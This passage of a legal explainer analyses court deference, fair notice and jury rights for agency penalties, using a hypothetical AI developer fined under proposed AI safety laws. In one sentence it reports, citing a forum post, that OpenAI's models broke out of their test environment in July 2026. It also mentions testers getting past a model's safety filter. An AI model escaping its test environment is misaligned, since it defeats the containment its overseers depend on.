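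## How far courts defer to the agency

Suppose again that Congress has let the Commerce Department impose safety penalties after a formal hearing, and that the department fines Larkfield. On appeal, a federal court would accept the department's factual findings and technical judgments as long as they were reasonable, but would decide for itself what the statute means. Larkfield would therefore have a better chance of winning if the department had misread the law than if it had misjudged the evidence. The court could also cancel a fine based on a correct reading of the law if Larkfield had no way of knowing what the law required.

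A court defers to an agency when it gives weight to the agency's view instead of deciding the point for itself. How much it defers depends on what it is reviewing.

| What the court reviews | Example from Larkfield's case | What the court asks |
|---|---|---|
| A finding of fact | When did Larkfield learn that someone was hurt? | Could a reasonable mind accept the finding on this record? |
| A technical prediction or policy choice | How likely was the untested model to help someone build a weapon? | Did the department consider what mattered and explain its choice rationally? |
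| The meaning of a statute | Is a risk "material" if it is very unlikely but very large? | What is the best reading? |
| The meaning of the agency's own rule | Does further training create a new "model" that needs its own test? | Is the rule truly ambiguous, and has the department earned deference? |

Courts can defer to an agency only if it has decided something. When an attorney general sues under SB 53 or section 1427 of the RAISE Act, the court has no agency findings on the breach to review. A court that holds a *de novo* trial after an FCC order gives the agency's findings no weight. State courts follow their own states' rules on deference.

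### Facts: substantial evidence

A court of appeals upholds an agency's finding of fact if substantial evidence supports it. The leading case on this test is the Supreme Court's *Universal Camera Corp. v. Labor Bd.* (1951). The labor board had found that a company fired an employee for testifying at a board hearing, although the examiner who heard the witnesses disagreed. Some courts had been upholding the board whenever they could find evidence on its side. The Supreme Court held that judges must consider the whole record, including the evidence against the agency, but may not overturn an agency's choice between "two fairly conflicting views" just because they would have chosen the other one.

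Suppose Count 3, the charge that Larkfield reported an incident late, depends on a phone call. A nurse testifies that she told the company on day 6 that an accident involving its model had injured someone. The employee who answered testifies that the nurse never mentioned an injury, and the company's log records only the time of the call. Larkfield's report on day 13 was late if the nurse is right, but on time if the employee is right, because the company would then have first heard of the injury on day 11.

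The under secretary believes the nurse. All three judges on the court of appeals find the employee more convincing, but they must uphold the under secretary's finding because a reasonable official could have believed the nurse. They could set it aside if phone records showed that her call never connected.

The administrative law judge's view also matters on appeal. In *Universal Camera*, the appeals court thought it had to ignore the examiner's findings once the board rejected them. The Supreme Court held that those findings remain part of the record and can weaken the agency's evidence, especially when the case depends on whom to believe. The appeals court then reconsidered and refused to enforce the board's order.

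The final order in Larkfield's case would be easier to challenge if the judge believed the chief engineer about Count 2, the false-statement charge, and the under secretary did not. The under secretary could strengthen the order by relying on documents, such as a release checklist with the test left blank, rather than on a different impression of the engineer's honesty.

An agency does not need much evidence to pass this test; the Supreme Court called the threshold "not high" in *Biestek v. Berryhill* (2019). In that case, a former construction worker had applied for disability benefits. An expert testified that he could still do certain jobs, including bench assembler, with 240,000 positions, and sorter, with 120,000. Her figures came partly from her own surveys, which she refused to hand over because they were in confidential client files.

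The Supreme Court held 6–3 that an expert's refusal to disclose data did not automatically disqualify her testimony. An expert with strong credentials, an accepted method and good answers can provide substantial evidence without disclosing the data. A less convincing expert's refusal may count against her.

The department could cite *Biestek* if a government tester refused to disclose the prompts that drew dangerous biological answers from Larkfield's model. But Social Security hearings are informal, and Biestek did not claim a procedural right to see the surveys. Larkfield would have a right to cross-examine witnesses at its formal hearing, and it could argue that it needed the prompts to do so. The judge could avoid the problem by letting Larkfield's lawyer and expert see them under seal.

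### Technical predictions and policy choices

Nobody can directly observe the chance that a model will help someone build a weapon, and experts may disagree about how much testing is enough. Courts review an agency's judgments on such questions under the arbitrary-and-capricious test, checking whether the agency considered the relevant factors and explained its choice rationally.

The standard version of the test comes from *Motor Vehicle Manufacturers Association v. State Farm* (1983). Federal regulators had required new cars to have either airbags or automatic seatbelts, then dropped the requirement. They reasoned that most carmakers would choose belts that people could detach, so the rule might save few lives. The Supreme Court unanimously found the decision arbitrary because the regulators had never considered requiring airbags alone. An agency also fails the test if it relies on factors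 that Congress did not want it to consider, contradicts its own evidence or reaches a conclusion too implausible to be a product of expertise.

The test is most lenient when an agency makes a scientific prediction. In *Baltimore Gas & Electric Co. v. Natural Resources Defense Council* (1983), the Nuclear Regulatory Commission had told its licensing boards to assume that permanently buried nuclear waste would release no radiation. No such burial site existed yet, so nobody could check the assumption. The Supreme Court unanimously upheld it because the commission had disclosed the uncertainty and other cautious estimates in its analysis partly made up for the optimistic one.

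In *Seven County Infrastructure Coalition v. Eagle County* (2025), the Supreme Court separated questions of law from technical judgment. A federal board had published more than 3,600 pages on the environmental effects of a planned 88-mile railroad in Utah, but an appeals court wanted more about the oil drilling and refining that the railroad might encourage. The Supreme Court reversed. Federal law requires a "detailed" environmental statement, and courts decide what "detailed" means. But the agency decides which details a particular statement needs, and courts should accept its choice if it falls within a broad range of reasonable ones.

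The same division would apply to AI. If a statute required a "detailed" safety framework, the court would interpret the word and then largely accept the department's view of which tests Larkfield should have described.

But *Seven County* may not fully apply to penalties. The Court deferred partly because the environmental statute requires an agency to study a project's effects but does not forbid harmful projects. The case also concerned an agency's review of its own decision to approve a project. A penalty punishes a company for something it has already done, so a court might examine the agency's reasoning more closely. According to Columbia Law School's *Seven County Infrastructure Coalition* (2025), it is also unclear whether the decision clarified the existing standard, changed it or created a new one.

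The FRONTIER Act and the discussion draft that preceded it, the U.S. House of Representatives' *The Great American AI Act* (2026), define "acceptable levels" of risk mitigation, and applying that definition would raise both kinds of question. The bill's test is whether a model's anticipated benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk. A court would decide whether "benefits" includes the developer's profits or only gains to the public. If the department had the power to apply the definition, the court would largely defer to its estimates of the benefits and the risk.

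*State Farm* would still limit the department. Suppose the department found Larkfield's mitigation unacceptable because the model contained too much biological knowledge, but never considered the filter that blocks dangerous answers. The court would probably set the decision aside for ignoring an important part of the problem. If the department had considered the filter and explained that testers got past it in 12 of 200 attempts, the court would probably uphold the decision, even if the judges would have trusted the filter more.

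The Administrative Procedure Act does not require courts to defer to private assessors like those the bill would license. An agency that adopted an assessor's conclusion would have to explain why it agreed.

### The meaning of the statute

From 1984 to 2024, courts reviewed an agency's interpretation of a statute under *Chevron v. Natural Resources Defense Council*. A court first asked whether Congress had clearly answered the question in dispute. If it had not, the court had to accept any permissible interpretation by the agency that administered the statute, even if the judges preferred another.

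The Supreme Court's *Loper Bright Enterprises v. Raimondo* (2024) ended the rule that courts must defer to an agency's reasonable reading of an ambiguous statute. Fishing companies had challenged a regulation that made them pay for government-required observers on their boats. The six-justice majority relied on section 706 of the Administrative Procedure Act, which directs the reviewing court to "decide all relevant questions of law". The section sets deferential standards for facts and policy but none for law, so the Court concluded that judges must determine the best reading of a statute themselves.

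The government had argued that Congress would want experts to resolve technical ambiguities. The majority answered that agencies have no special skill in interpreting statutes, and that courts can learn the technical background from the agency's arguments. Justice Elena Kagan, who dissented, had used AI as an example at oral argument, suggesting that Congress could hardly predict its development a week ahead and would want an agency to fill the gaps.

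An agency's interpretation can still persuade a court. Under *Skidmore v. Swift & Co.* (1944), its weight depends on how thoroughly the agency considered the question, how well it reasoned and whether it has been consistent. An interpretation is especially useful if the agency adopted it soon after the statute passed and has kept it since. One that first appeared in Larkfield's charging letter would carry much less weight.

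Commentators disagree about how much has changed. *Skidmore in the Post-Loper Bright Era of Environmental Law* (Jacobi and Mickel, 2025) argues that this persuasive weight is now central. *A New Age Dawns on First Street* (Mulvey and Pepson, 2026) stresses the Supreme Court's emphasis on independent judgment in its 2024–25 term. Mulvey worked on the challengers' brief in *Loper Bright*. The two views are compatible, because a judge can learn from an agency's explanation without having to follow it, but how readily the judge is persuaded matters in a close case.

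The proposed FRONTIER Act would require developers to report "loss of control" of a model even if nobody is hurt, and lawyers could argue about what that term means. The forum post *Congress Moves at Tech Pace*, by a writer who is not a lawyer, interprets it to cover any model that breaks out of its test environment, as OpenAI's models did in July 2026. A developer could reply that it still had control if its staff could shut the model down immediately. A court would now choose the better reading, whereas under *Chevron* it would have accepted any permissible reading from the department.

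### Where law ends and fact begins

Whether a risk counts as "catastrophic" depends partly on law and partly on evidence. In Larkfield's case, Congress has copied the definitions in the RAISE Act, which covers a "foreseeable and material" risk that a model will materially contribute to a disaster. The disaster must kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or cause more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident of certain kinds.

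Suppose the department estimates a 1-in-10,000 chance that Larkfield's model will help cause 100,000 deaths. A court would review that estimate deferentially, but would decide for itself whether "material" refers only to probability or also to the size of the harm. If it refers only to probability, Larkfield could argue that 1 in 10,000 is too small to count. If the size of the harm also matters, the expected toll is ten deaths, and the risk looks much harder to dismiss.

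After the court chose a reading, someone would still have to decide whether this risk met it. In the 1940s, the Supreme Court sometimes deferred to agencies on such questions. For example, it accepted the labor board's conclusion that newsboys were "employees" because it thought Congress had assigned that decision to the board. In *Loper Bright*, the majority said these cases were limited to decisions closely tied to the facts and noted that courts had followed them inconsistently. The department would therefore argue that its conclusion was a finding about this model, while Larkfield would argue that it was an interpretation of the word "material".

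A duty to follow "widely accepted" testing practices would cause a similar dispute. A court would decide whose acceptance counts, such as whether to include independent researchers as well as developers. The department would find out what those people do. If only five companies built frontier models and three tested the final version of every model, a court might not agree that the practice was widely accepted. If one more company adopted it, the share would rise from 60 to 80 percent, so the answer could change between Larkfield's release and its hearing. The department should therefore look at what companies were doing on the release date.

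### Penalty cases since *Loper Bright*

Courts sometimes side with the agency even when they review its legal interpretation independently. In June 2025 the Second Circuit, the federal appeals court for New York, Connecticut and Vermont, upheld a penalty of about $47 million that the FCC had imposed on Verizon for failing to protect customers' location data. Verizon argued that the statute did not cover this data, but the court interpreted the statute for itself and agreed with the FCC. It also rejected Verizon's claim that the penalty exceeded the legal cap. In August 2025 the D.C. Circuit similarly upheld penalties totaling $92 million against Sprint and T-Mobile.

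Whether a skipped test counts as one violation or a new one each day also depends on what the statute means. A court would decide that question independently, even if the department could impose the FRONTIER Act's penalties itself.

A company may also be able to challenge an interpretation years after the agency adopted it. *McLaughlin Chiropractic Associates v. McKesson* (2025) was a private suit over unwanted fax advertisements. The FCC had decided that the law did not cover faxes received through online services. The Supreme Court ruled 6–3 that the trial court was not bound by that decision, even though only appeals courts can hear direct challenges to such FCC orders. Trial courts in enforcement cases must normally interpret the statute themselves unless Congress has provided otherwise. If an attorney general sued Larkfield for a penalty, the company could therefore dispute a federal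 agency's interpretation even if it had not challenged it earlier.

### When Congress tells the agency to define a term

Congress can still give an agency the power to decide what a word means. In *Loper Bright*, the majority cited a law requiring companies to report defects that could create a "substantial safety hazard", as defined by the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's regulations. Congress can also use a flexible word such as "appropriate" or "reasonable", which may leave the agency some choice.

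The wording of an AI safety statute could therefore decide who has the last word.

| Wording in the statute | Who decides what it requires | What Larkfield could argue |
|---|---|---|
| "Acceptable levels of mitigation", with no definition | The court | Its interpretation is better than the department's |
| "Acceptable levels of mitigation", with a definition in the statute | The court, which interprets the definition | Its interpretation of the definition is better |
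| "Acceptable levels of mitigation, as defined by the Under Secretary's regulations" | The Under Secretary, within limits that the court sets | The regulation exceeds those limits or lacks a rational explanation |
| "Appropriate mitigation, in the Under Secretary's judgment" | The Under Secretary, within limits that the court sets | The judgment ignores something important or contradicts the evidence |

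In the last two cases, the court follows Congress's choice to give the agency discretion. It decides how far that discretion goes and then checks the agency's reasoning. The Under Secretary could reasonably define acceptable mitigation as resisting 97 percent of attempts at misuse in a specified test, but could not use a power over catastrophic risk to regulate copyright.

The Congressional Research Service's *Loper Bright Enterprises v. Raimondo and the Future of Agency Interpretations* also notes that courts can still find that a statute gives an agency discretion. But they can no longer infer that discretion merely because the statute is unclear, so Congress has a strong reason to state it explicitly.

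The U.S. House of Representatives bill defines "acceptable levels" in its own text, so courts would decide what that definition means. But the bill would let the Under Secretary write minimum requirements for safety frameworks, and courts would defer more to those choices. The bill's sponsors can still change the wording. In September, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026) reported that the bill was with the House Energy and Commerce Committee and that Representative Jay Obernolte hoped for a hearing in November.

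Congress must also give the agency some guidance on how to use its power. The Supreme Court has long required an "intelligible principle". In *FCC v. Consumers' Research* (2025), it held 6–3 that Congress had provided one for the charges that fund telephone and internet subsidies. An instruction to define "catastrophic risk" by considering likely deaths, injuries and damage would probably be enough.

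### The meaning of the agency's own rules

An agency can still win deference when the unclear text is in its own regulation rather than a statute. The Supreme Court set the test in *Kisor v. Wilkie* (2019), in which James Kisor, a Vietnam veteran seeking earlier disability benefits, disputed the Department of Veterans Affairs' interpretation of the word "relevant" in one of its rules. The Court kept *Auer* deference, the older doctrine of deferring to agencies on their own rules, but limited it.

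Suppose the Commerce Department's regulation requires developers to "test each model before release", and the department argues that any further training creates a new model that needs its own test. To win deference, the department would have to satisfy the court on five points.

1. **The rule is genuinely ambiguous.** The court must first try to settle the meaning from the rule's text, structure, history and purpose. If another clause defines "model" to include every later version, the rule is clear and deference is unnecessary.
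2. **The department's interpretation is reasonable.** It must fall within the range of meanings that remain after that effort. Reading "before release" to allow a test a week afterward would fail.
3. **It is the department's official position.** Published guidance might qualify. A speech by a mid-level official would not.
4. **It draws on the department's expertise.** How much training can change a model's abilities is a technical matter. The meaning of an ordinary property-law term would not be.
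5. **It is a fair and considered judgment.** The department can't invent an interpretation to defend a fine it has already imposed, or surprise developers by penalizing conduct that it had long ignored.

If the department failed on any of these points, the court could still find its interpretation persuasive but would not have to follow it. The department also could not gain deference by copying "acceptable levels of mitigation" from the statute into a regulation and then interpreting the copy. The Supreme Court has refused deference when a rule merely repeats the statute, because the agency has added no expertise.

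In a part of her *Kisor* opinion that only three other justices joined, Kagan explained why Congress might want this kind of deference. An airport ban on liquids and gels clearly covers water, but deciding whether it covers truffle pâté requires knowing what makes liquids dangerous. Similarly, whether the duty to test covers a model with slightly more biology training depends on the risk the rule is meant to reduce.

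The doctrine's legal basis looks weaker since *Loper Bright*. One sentence of section 706 requires courts both to decide questions of law and to determine the meaning of an agency's actions, including its regulations. Kagan argued that this left room for deference, but the majority in *Loper Bright* rejected a similar argument about statutes. *Loper Bright* did not overrule *Kisor*, and lower courts must follow *Kisor* until the Supreme Court overrules it. A developer with a good case about an unclear rule should therefore preserve the argument that *Kisor* is wrong.

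### Fair notice

A company can lose the argument about what a rule means and still escape the fine, because due process does not allow the government to punish a company under a standard the company could not have known.

In *General Electric Co. v. EPA* (1995), the D.C. Circuit upheld the EPA's interpretation of its own rules but canceled the $25,000 fine based on it. General Electric was disposing of toxic chemicals from old electrical transformers by flushing them out with a solvent, distilling some of the used solvent for reuse, and then burning the rest. The EPA interpreted its rules to forbid the distillation. The court asked whether a company acting in good faith could have identified the required standard with "ascertainable certainty" from the regulations and the agency's other public statements. It canceled the fine because the rules were unclear and the EPA's own offices had disagreed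 about them.

In *FCC v. Fox Television Stations* (2012), the Supreme Court voted 8–0 to set aside orders that applied a new FCC policy to earlier broadcasts by Fox and ABC. Fox had broadcast isolated expletives at two awards shows, and ABC had shown about seven seconds of nudity in a police drama. In 2004, after those broadcasts, the FCC announced that even a brief expletive could be indecent. It later fined ABC and its affiliates about $1.24 million under the new policy. The FCC pointed to a 1960 statement suggesting that televised nudity might be indecent, but the Court thought this was too little warning when other FCC decisions had treated brief nudity as acceptable.

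These cases protect companies more than the fairness condition in *Kisor* does. An agency that fails that condition loses deference but may still persuade the court that its interpretation is right. Without fair notice, the agency can't collect the penalty even if its interpretation is right, though it can usually still require the company to comply in the future.

### Can a developer hide behind its own vague promise?

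Larkfield's framework promises a biological-weapons test before each release. Because the company chose that wording itself, it has little basis for arguing that it lacked fair notice that it had to run some test on each model. It would have a better fair-notice defense if the framework promised only "appropriate testing" and the department fined it for relying on a test of an earlier version.

Larkfield would argue that nothing in the statute, the regulations or its own framework required it to test the final version. The department would reply that Larkfield knew what it had promised. That is only partly right, because Larkfield knew the wording but not necessarily how the department would interpret "appropriate" two years later.

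Evidence from outside the framework could settle the matter:

- If Larkfield had tested the final version of its last three models, or its emails described such a test as required, it could hardly claim surprise.
- If the department had published guidance before the release stating that appropriate testing must cover the final version, Larkfield had fair notice.
- If the department knew that Larkfield had relied on earlier versions for its last three releases and never objected, the company would have a strong defense.

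It is unclear how far a court would defer to the department's reading of the framework. A framework is neither a statute nor an agency rule, so *Loper Bright* and *Kisor* do not directly apply. Courts have sometimes deferred to energy regulators on the meaning of contracts those regulators supervise. But Larkfield wrote its own framework, and the department has no special knowledge of what the company meant. A court would probably interpret the document for itself but accept the department's supported findings about how Larkfield's staff had used it.

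The department might do better to charge Larkfield with publishing an inadequate framework. The RAISE Act requires developers to describe their testing methods in detail, and "appropriate testing" doesn't describe any method. Larkfield could again argue that it didn't know how much detail the law required. That defense would be weak for a framework that promised only "appropriate testing", but stronger for one that named a test without listing the prompts. A published example of an adequate description would give developers notice and remove most doubts about how much detail is required.

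### Should the standards be flexible?

The case for flexible standards is that Congress cannot list the right tests for models that nobody has built yet. A statute that named a specific test would keep requiring it after developers had found a better one, and a company could comply while ignoring a new danger. An agency can investigate, consult researchers and change its requirements more quickly than Congress can. When Rep. Jay Obernolte introduced the FRONTIER Act, he argued that Congress must ensure that regulation "keeps pace" with rapid advances in AI, according to his office.

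Ripon Advance reports that in the same announcement he promised developers "clear rules of the road". A flexible standard makes that promise harder to keep. If "acceptable" means whatever the department decides after an accident, a careful company cannot know in advance how much testing is enough. It may delay a useful model unnecessarily, while a less careful competitor releases one and disputes the meaning of "acceptable" later.

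Critics of *Auer* deference add that it encourages agencies to write vague rules and fill in the meaning when it suits them. Kagan replied in *Kisor* that nobody had identified a regulation that an agency had made vague for this reason. Agencies also have reasons to prefer clear rules, which are easier for companies to follow and harder for the next administration to reinterpret. This is a good answer to the claim about motive, but a rule can also be vague because the agency did not know enough to be precise. A developer facing a fine has the same difficulty knowing what the rule requires, whatever the reason it is vague.

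Congress could get much of the benefit of both approaches by putting a broad duty in the statute and telling the agency to define the required tests by regulation. The agency could then update the tests as models change and penalize only releases that came after the update. But an agency normally has to propose a regulation, accept public comments and answer the important ones, which can take a year or more. During that time, a developer might release a model with a danger that the existing tests miss.

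The agency could publish interim guidance more quickly. Guidance does not bind developers by itself, but it can show how the agency interprets an existing duty, and it makes a later claim of surprise harder to believe. If the danger were urgent, an emergency order like the one proposed in the FRONTIER Act could stop the release without punishing the developer for its earlier conduct. These alternatives weaken the argument for fining companies under a standard the agency explains only afterward.

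## When a developer can insist on a jury

If the Commerce Department fined Larkfield through its own hearing, a court would probably cancel the fine for Count 2, the false statement, because no jury had decided the facts. Larkfield would have a reasonable argument against the fine for Count 1, the skipped test, but a weak one against the fine for Count 3, the late report. The Supreme Court could change all of this in a case about a New Jersey vegetable farm, which it is likely to decide by the end of June 2027.

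The problem arises only when a federal agency imposes a binding penalty itself. If the U.S. attorney general sued Larkfield under the FRONTIER Act, the company could demand a jury on all three counts.

### The Seventh Amendment and the two-step test

The Seventh Amendment provides that in "Suits at common law" worth more than $20, "the right of trial by jury shall be preserved". The $20 threshold has never risen with inflation, so practically any fine exceeds it. When the states ratified the Amendment in 1791, courts of law used juries and mainly awarded money, while courts of equity had no juries and mainly issued orders, such as an order to return property. The Amendment protects the right to a jury in cases like those that courts of law heard, including cases over claims that Congress created later.

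The Supreme Court's *SEC v. Jarkesy* (2024) applies the Amendment to agency penalties in two steps.

1. **Is the claim "legal in nature"?** A court compares the claim with those that courts of law used to hear. It also looks at the remedy, which matters more. Money meant to punish or deter is a legal remedy, while an order to hand back unjust gains is generally an equitable one.
2. **Does the public rights exception apply?** Congress may let an agency decide certain disputes without a jury if the executive branch or Congress could historically have settled them without a court.

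The Congressional Research Service lists the recognized categories of public rights as revenue collection, foreign commerce, immigration, tribal relations, public lands, public benefits and patents. Private rights include ordinary claims for fraud or breach of contract. The public rights exception does not appear in the Constitution's text, and the Supreme Court has never fully defined it, so most current disputes are about step two.

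Step two also involves Article III, which gives the judicial power to the federal courts. If a claim concerns private rights, an independent federal judge must decide it, even when the remedy is equitable and the company has no right to a jury.

### From *Atlas Roofing* to *Granfinanciera*

*Atlas Roofing Co. v. Occupational Safety and Health Review Commission* (1977) is the best precedent for letting an agency fine AI developers. After a worker died at each of two companies' sites, federal officials proposed fining the companies $7,500 and $600 for breaking safety rules. The companies argued that only a jury could find them liable.

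The Supreme Court unanimously disagreed. Congress had created a new claim that was "unknown to the common law", so it could let an agency decide it. The Court also described public rights as including cases in which the government sues "in its sovereign capacity" to enforce rights created by statute, a description that would fit almost every civil penalty.

Ten years later, in *Tull v. United States* (1987), the Supreme Court took a wider view of the jury right. The government had sued a Virginia property developer in federal court for more than $22 million, accusing him of filling in wetlands without a permit. The Clean Water Act had created this claim, so it did not exist in 1791. But the Court found that courts had historically treated government suits for statutory penalties as actions in debt, which juries heard. It unanimously held that a jury must decide whether the developer had broken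 the law.

Seven justices also held that a judge could set the amount. They reasoned that Congress could have fixed the penalty itself, so it could leave the calculation to judges. Justices Antonin Scalia and John Paul Stevens thought the jury should also decide the amount. In 1998 the Court gave juries the power to set statutory damages in copyright suits, but it did not change the rule for government penalties.

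In a federal suit against Larkfield, then, a jury would decide whether the company broke its framework, and a judge would choose a penalty up to the cap. It is less clear who would decide how many days a breach lasted. The number of days affects the penalty, because the FRONTIER Act's cap depends on it, but it is also a fact about what the company did. In *Southern Union Co. v. United States* (2012), the Supreme Court held that a jury must find the facts that set the maximum criminal fine, such as the number of days a violation lasted. That ruling is based on the separate right to a jury in criminal cases, so Larkfield could cite it only as an analogy.

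*Granfinanciera, S.A. v. Nordberg* (1989) limited Congress's power to move old claims to new forums. A bankruptcy trustee sued to recover $1.7 million that a company had allegedly transferred to cheat its creditors. Congress had assigned such claims to bankruptcy judges, who lack the independence of Article III judges, and had let them decide without juries. The Supreme Court held 6–3 that the defendants could still demand a jury. It reasoned that English courts of law had heard similar suits in the 18th century, and that the right to a jury depended on the substance of the claim rather than the label or forum Congress had given it.

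Justice Byron White, who had written *Atlas Roofing*, dissented in *Granfinanciera* and suggested that it might have overruled his earlier decision. But both sides in *Granfinanciera* were private, so for the next 35 years agencies could argue that *Atlas Roofing* still governed cases brought by the government.

### *SEC v. Jarkesy*

Between 2007 and 2010, George Jarkesy launched two hedge funds that raised about $24 million from 120 investors. The SEC accused him and his firm of misrepresenting how they invested, lying about who audited the funds, and inflating the funds' value to collect higher fees. In her dissent, Sotomayor noted that the accounting firm they named never audited the funds.

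The SEC decided its fraud case against George Jarkesy in-house, as the Dodd-Frank Act had allowed since 2010, and ordered him and his firm to pay $300,000. The Fifth Circuit canceled the order. On June 27, 2024, the Supreme Court agreed by six votes to three that Jarkesy and his firm were entitled to a jury.

Chief Justice John Roberts, writing for the majority, began with the remedy, which he considered "all but dispositive". The securities laws tie the penalty to the offender's culpability, past violations and the need for deterrence, and the SEC doesn't have to give the money to victims, so the penalty's purpose was to punish and deter. The claim also resembled common-law fraud, because both concern lies about important facts and Congress had borrowed the word "fraud" from the common law. The two did not have to match exactly. For example, the SEC can win without showing that anyone lost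 money, but a private person suing for fraud cannot.

At step two, the majority reviewed the recognized public rights and found that securities fraud was not among them. The SEC had argued that the public rights exception applied because the government itself was enforcing a new statutory duty. The Supreme Court rejected this argument, holding that neither the government's presence in a case nor the greater efficiency of agency hearings is enough for the exception to apply.

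The majority also had to distinguish *Atlas Roofing*. Roberts compared the workplace rules in that case to a "detailed building code". The rules set the angle of a trench wall at 90 degrees in solid rock, 63 degrees in compacted gravel and 26 degrees in loose sand. He concluded that these rules, unlike the law on securities fraud, did not borrow from the common law. The majority declined to decide whether the Court's later cases had already overruled *Atlas Roofing*.

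Sotomayor, joined by Justices Elena Kagan and Ketanji Brown Jackson, argued that the distinction fails because workplace safety law resembles negligence about as closely as securities law resembles fraud, and securities rules can be just as detailed as rules about trenches. She considered *Atlas Roofing* the controlling case because the government was enforcing a duty owed to the public.

Sotomayor warned that the ruling cast doubt on the more than 200 statutes that let agencies impose penalties. The SEC could go back to suing in court, but some agencies, including the workplace and mine safety commissions, have no such alternative under their current statutes. The majority answered that it was deciding only about penalties for fraud. She did not believe its reasoning would be confined to fraud cases.

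### Does every penalty require a jury?

A company can make a strong case that a fine for a late report needs a jury as much as a fine for fraud does. *Tull* treats government suits for penalties as actions in debt, whatever the underlying offense. *Jarkesy* makes the remedy nearly decisive at step one and, at step two, presumes that a court should hear the case.

The fines in *Atlas Roofing* also punished and deterred. Sotomayor pointed out that if such a penalty alone were enough to require a jury, that case must have been wrong. The majority instead distinguished the case by comparing the claims, which would have been pointless if the penalty had settled the question.

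The two decisions fit together best if a penalty satisfies step one but doesn't by itself defeat the public rights exception at step two. On this reading, only a court can decide a claim that resembles a common-law suit, but *Atlas Roofing* still lets an agency decide a truly new kind of claim created by Congress. Lower courts must therefore follow *Atlas Roofing* without knowing how closely a claim can resemble a common-law suit before an agency can no longer decide it.

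### How lower courts have divided

Courts have reached different results depending on the agency, and sometimes on how closely they looked for a common-law ancestor.

**Aviation.** In *Axalta Coating Systems v. FAA* (2025), the Third Circuit, the federal appeals court for Pennsylvania, New Jersey and Delaware, upheld a fine that the Federal Aviation Administration had imposed in-house for badly packaged flammable paint. The court held that the company had no right to a jury because the technical rules on hazardous shipments were like the trench safety rules in *Atlas Roofing*.

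In *Ortega v. OCC* (2025), the Fifth Circuit rejected a claim to a jury trial by two officers of a failed Texas bank who had been fined by the national bank regulator. The same court had ruled for Jarkesy, so even judges skeptical of agency penalties do not consider all of them invalid.

A court blocked the Food and Drug Administration from seeking penalties over adulterated tobacco products, according to Notice & Comment's *Finding Jarkesy's Limit*. If other courts adopted that reasoning, it would threaten penalties well outside finance, because many safety rules govern what a company may sell.

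**Labor.** Notice & Comment also describes a court order that stopped the National Labor Relations Board from seeking compensation for mistreated workers' indirect losses. Compensation is a traditional legal remedy, though not a penalty. But the decision is a weak precedent because the court said little about which common-law claim the case resembled and did not discuss public rights.

The Fifth Circuit threw out an FTC order against Intuit, the maker of TurboTax, over its ads for "free" tax preparation. The order required Intuit to stop deceptive advertising but imposed no penalty. An AI regulator might therefore have to go to court even to stop a developer from making a false safety claim, at least in the Fifth Circuit.

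The Notice & Comment article argues that many courts have refused to extend *Jarkesy* and that courts in the Fifth Circuit have extended it furthest. Its author works for a legal group that filed a brief supporting the FCC in *FCC v. AT&T*, so he has a side in the debate. But the Supreme Court did reverse the Fifth Circuit in that case, holding that the FCC's orders needed no jury because they did not bind the companies.

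The Fifth Circuit had compared the duty to take reasonable care of customers' location data to the ordinary duty of care in negligence. The Supreme Court reversed without deciding whether that comparison was right, so a developer can still make it.

### The farm case now before the Supreme Court

In 2015 Sun Valley Orchards, a New Jersey farm, hired about 96 foreign workers under the H-2A visa program for seasonal farm work. Employers in the program must file a job order that describes the pay, housing and meals they will provide. The Labor Department accused the farm of breaking the terms of its job order.

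The government's allegations against the farm include crowded bedrooms and a kitchen where a supervisor sold beer and soft drinks instead of letting workers cook (Fritze, *Supreme Court takes up appeal from Trump administration over living conditions*, 2026). In 2019 an administrative law judge ordered the farm to pay $211,800 in penalties and $344,945 in back wages, according to Townhall's *The Prosecutor Shouldn't Also Wear the Robe* (2026), an opinion column that supports the farm.

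Most of the penalty was for something close to Count 2. The job order said workers could cook for themselves, but the farm sold them a meal plan. The department imposed $198,450 in penalties for this, about 94 percent of the total, according to Reason's *The Government Fined This Farm Over $550,000* (2025). The farm blamed a contractor's paperwork error and argued that the meal plan itself was legal.

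The Third Circuit ruled for the farm in July 2025. Judge Thomas Hardiman (2025) treated the dispute as one about an employment agreement, a traditional subject for courts. He accepted that agencies could decide some H-2A matters, such as removing ineligible workers, but not every program violation, according to Legal Newsline's *SCOTUS will decide if Labor Dept. acts as judge and jury*. Bloomberg Government's *Third Circuit Deals Blow to Labor Judges in Farmworker Case* explains that the rules at issue protected American workers' wages and did not directly control who entered the country.

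The same court had upheld the fine for the badly packed paint that year. The two rulings are consistent if the form of the duty matters, because the paint rules gave technical instructions while the farm had made promises to its workers. Legal Newsline reports that a Maryland lawn company lost a challenge similar to the farm's in the lower courts and is appealing.

On April 27, 2026, the Supreme Court agreed to hear the government's appeal in *Department of Labor v. Sun Valley Orchards, LLC* (2026). It will consider only whether Article III prevents the Labor Department from deciding these cases and whether Congress authorized it to decide them. The statute lets the department impose "appropriate penalties", but McClain and Johnson (2026), in *Brief in Opposition*, dispute that this includes the power to hold its own trials.

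The government's main argument is that hiring foreign workers is a privilege. The Justice Department's *Reply Brief for the Petitioners* (2026) says employers may bring in workers only if they comply with the rules on pay and conditions. Enforcing those rules would then be part of controlling immigration, a recognized public right. The Cato Institute's *Farm Owners Accused of Labor Violations Have the Right to a Federal*, which describes its brief for the farm, replies that this would stretch the public-rights exception to cover every work contract connected to immigration. It also argues that the government can't make a company give up its right to a court to join a program.

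The justices heard the case on November 10 and had not decided it by early December. They seemed divided. KJZZ's *Supreme Court seems split over federal agencies' ability to fine for law* (2026) reports that Roberts suggested the government was using its broad power over immigration beyond its purpose. Justice Clarence Thomas also doubted that immigration could justify the penalties. Homeland Security Newswire's *U.S. Supreme Court appears split on migrant labor dispute* reports that Kagan compared the farm's alleged conduct to visa fraud and insisted that H-2A was an immigration program.

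Justice Brett Kavanaugh's questions did not clearly favor either side. He called *Tull* "a fairly definitive statement" on civil penalties, according to Townhall, which suggests some sympathy for sending all civil penalty cases to court. But he also complained that the farm's proposed rule was unclear. Neither side can count on his vote, since questions at argument are a poor guide to how justices will vote.

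Kagan asked why agencies should not always go to court. Sarah Harris, arguing for the government, told her that this would be "catastrophic" because the government lacks the resources to bring every case, KJZZ reports. The Labor Department's wage division ordered $5.8 million in penalties in similar cases in 2024, according to Legal Newsline. The argument about limited resources is much weaker for frontier AI because there are few developers.

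The decision could affect AI safety penalties in several ways:

- **The farm wins on the statute.** The Court could hold that Congress never authorized the department's hearings and leave the constitutional question open. Drafters of an AI bill would then need to state clearly that the agency may decide cases.
- **The government wins because of immigration.** This would do little for an AI regulator, whose work has no connection with visas.
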